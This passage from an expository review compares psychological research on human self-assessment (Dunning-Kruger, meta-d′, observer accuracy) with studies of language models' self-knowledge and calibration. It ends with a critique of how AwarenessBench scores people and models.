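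People who know someone well can predict that person's behavior better than a stranger who has five facts about them. Dunning cites a study in which roommates and parents were more accurate than the student at predicting how long the student's romance would last.

### Traits people know well and badly

How well people know themselves also depends on the trait. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire predicts that people know their inner traits, such as anxiety and optimism, better than others do, because others can't easily see their thoughts and feelings. Friends should be better judges of overt behavior, such as how funny or assertive someone is, because people can't easily see their own behavior from outside.

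For some inner traits, people know themselves better than others do partly by definition. Vazire writes that someone who feels extraordinarily proud has high self-esteem, whatever their friends think. Researchers have more to check a model's self-reports against, because they can create the internal state themselves through concept injection. On overt behavior, models resemble people at their least accurate, since their self-described verbosity was only weakly related to how much they wrote.

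### Ability and the Dunning-Kruger dispute

Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their measured performance. *Flawed Self-Assessment* (Dunning, Heath and Suls, 2004) gives two reasons for such weak correlations. People rarely have all the information they need to judge themselves accurately, and they neglect some of the information they do have.

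The most comparable result for models is from Moran and Whiting's pairwise comparison, where the relationship was close to zero. But a yes-or-no answer about one problem is much noisier than a rating compared with performance on a whole test, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

The best-known claim about human self-assessment is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. In Kruger and Dunning's 1999 experiments, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice its absence. *Unskilled and optimistic* lists task difficulty and regression to the mean as other contributors.

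A weak correlation can produce most of the pattern without any difference in insight. Suppose everyone follows the same rule:

self-estimate = 65 + 0.29 × (true percentile − 50)

People in the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would place themselves at about 54, which is 42 points too high. Those in the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, would place themselves at about 76, which is 12 points too low. For Kruger and Dunning's explanation to hold, the data would have to show something more, such as less skilled people's estimates being more scattered around this line. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for this in the intelligence scores of 929 people and did not find it. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) found support for the original explanation using a model of how people judge whether their individual answers are right. The artifact seems to account for much of the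 familiar graph, but low performers may still be somewhat worse at spotting their errors.

Suvarna and colleagues found the same pattern on terminal tasks, where the weakest model was the most overconfident. A person who has a bad day on a test will land in the bottom group and appear overconfident. This part of the artifact is easier to deal with in models, because researchers can give a model the same test many times.

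### Confidence and meta-d′

AUROC has a weakness that psychologists have tried to fix. It tends to be higher when the task is easier, even if insight is the same. Suppose people judge whether a faint pattern is on the left or right of a screen. Signal detection theory measures how well they tell the two apart with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of left-hand patterns they call "left", F is the share of right-hand patterns they call "left", and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 69% and F is 31%, d′ is 1.

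The measure meta-d′ starts from the confidence ratings instead. It is the d′ that a person would need to produce those ratings if their confidence used all the evidence behind their decisions. Dividing it by the real d′ separates insight from performance:

| Person | Correct answers | d′ | AUROC of confidence | meta-d′ | meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 84% | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
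| C | 84% | 2 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, A and B both make full use of their evidence, but B has a higher AUROC because B sees the patterns better. C sees the patterns as well as B does but has the same AUROC as A, and the ratio shows that C's confidence leaves much of the evidence unused.

Comparisons of AUROC between models with different success rates may have the same problem. Meta-d′ suits confidence in simple choices a person has already made, not forecasts of whether a program will work, so it isn't a ready-made solution for most of these comparisons.

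Human confidence is also an indirect measure of performance. Fleming's 2024 review, *Metacognition and Confidence*, treats it as an inference that draws on people's beliefs about the world and about their own minds, which can be wrong. Models in the Delegate Game also relied on misleading cues. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* notes that the metacognitive abilities of people and models can sometimes look quite similar, but Ackerman judged that models' metacognition seems different in kind from people's.

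### Memory, feedback and copies

People remember much of what they have done, and others tell them about it. A model in a new conversation has neither source unless someone puts a record in the prompt. These sources should give people a large advantage, but people don't always use them. Dunning reports that students put too much weight on the score they were aiming for when predicting their own exam results, but used past achievement to predict other students' results. GPT-4.1 likewise barely changed its forecasts as its failed contracts accumulated in the prompt.

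Models are better experimental subjects than people in some respects. Researchers can run the same model on both versions of a prompt and measure the effect on that model, instead of comparing groups of people. This removes one of Smith and Miller's objections. Researchers can also give a model randomly chosen preferences, which psychologists can't do with people.

Models can be copied, which makes the comparison with an observer harder to interpret. A model can have near-twins that predict it almost as well as it predicts itself, while no human observer is nearly identical to the person being observed. Similarity could matter in human studies too, since people resemble themselves more than they resemble any observer. Morris and colleagues found no relationship between an observer's accuracy and having a similar background to the person observed, but people who share an age group or income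 are still much less alike than two nearly identical models.

### People and models on AwarenessBench

AwarenessBench (Li et al.) compared 18 models with 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers on 153 questions about metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100, against 66.7 for the engineers, 65.8 for the PhD students and 62.7 for the high-school students. The median model scored 57.9. The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness and by 18.1% on metacognition.

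People's lead in self-awareness is much less informative than it looks. Two of the four self-awareness tasks don't work for people, so Li and colleagues left them out of the human test. One of these measures how consistently someone answers when asked ten times for a favorite ice cream flavor, which is trivial for anyone who remembers the last answer. After a pilot, they fixed people's score at 100% for self-recognition, one of the two remaining tasks. Suppose people and a model both score 60 on the other task and the model scores 50 on self-recognition. People would then average 80 and the model 55, so the fixed score alone would give people a 45% lead.

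One metacognition task uses a questionnaire on which people and models rate statements about their own insight, such as "I can deal with the problem voluntarily imposing or inhibiting a behavior on myself." Higher ratings earn more points whether or not they are accurate, so a model that overrates itself would score well. Another task rewards calibration but not discrimination.

The rest of the self-awareness score comes from a task in which a person or model says whether they know how to solve a very hard question. A "no" counts as correct if their answer to the question was wrong. As in the yes-or-no authorship test, they can score high by always saying "no", and here they only need to recognize that the questions are hard for nearly everyone. Measuring whether they say "yes" more often to questions they get right than to questions they get wrong would not reward that strategy.
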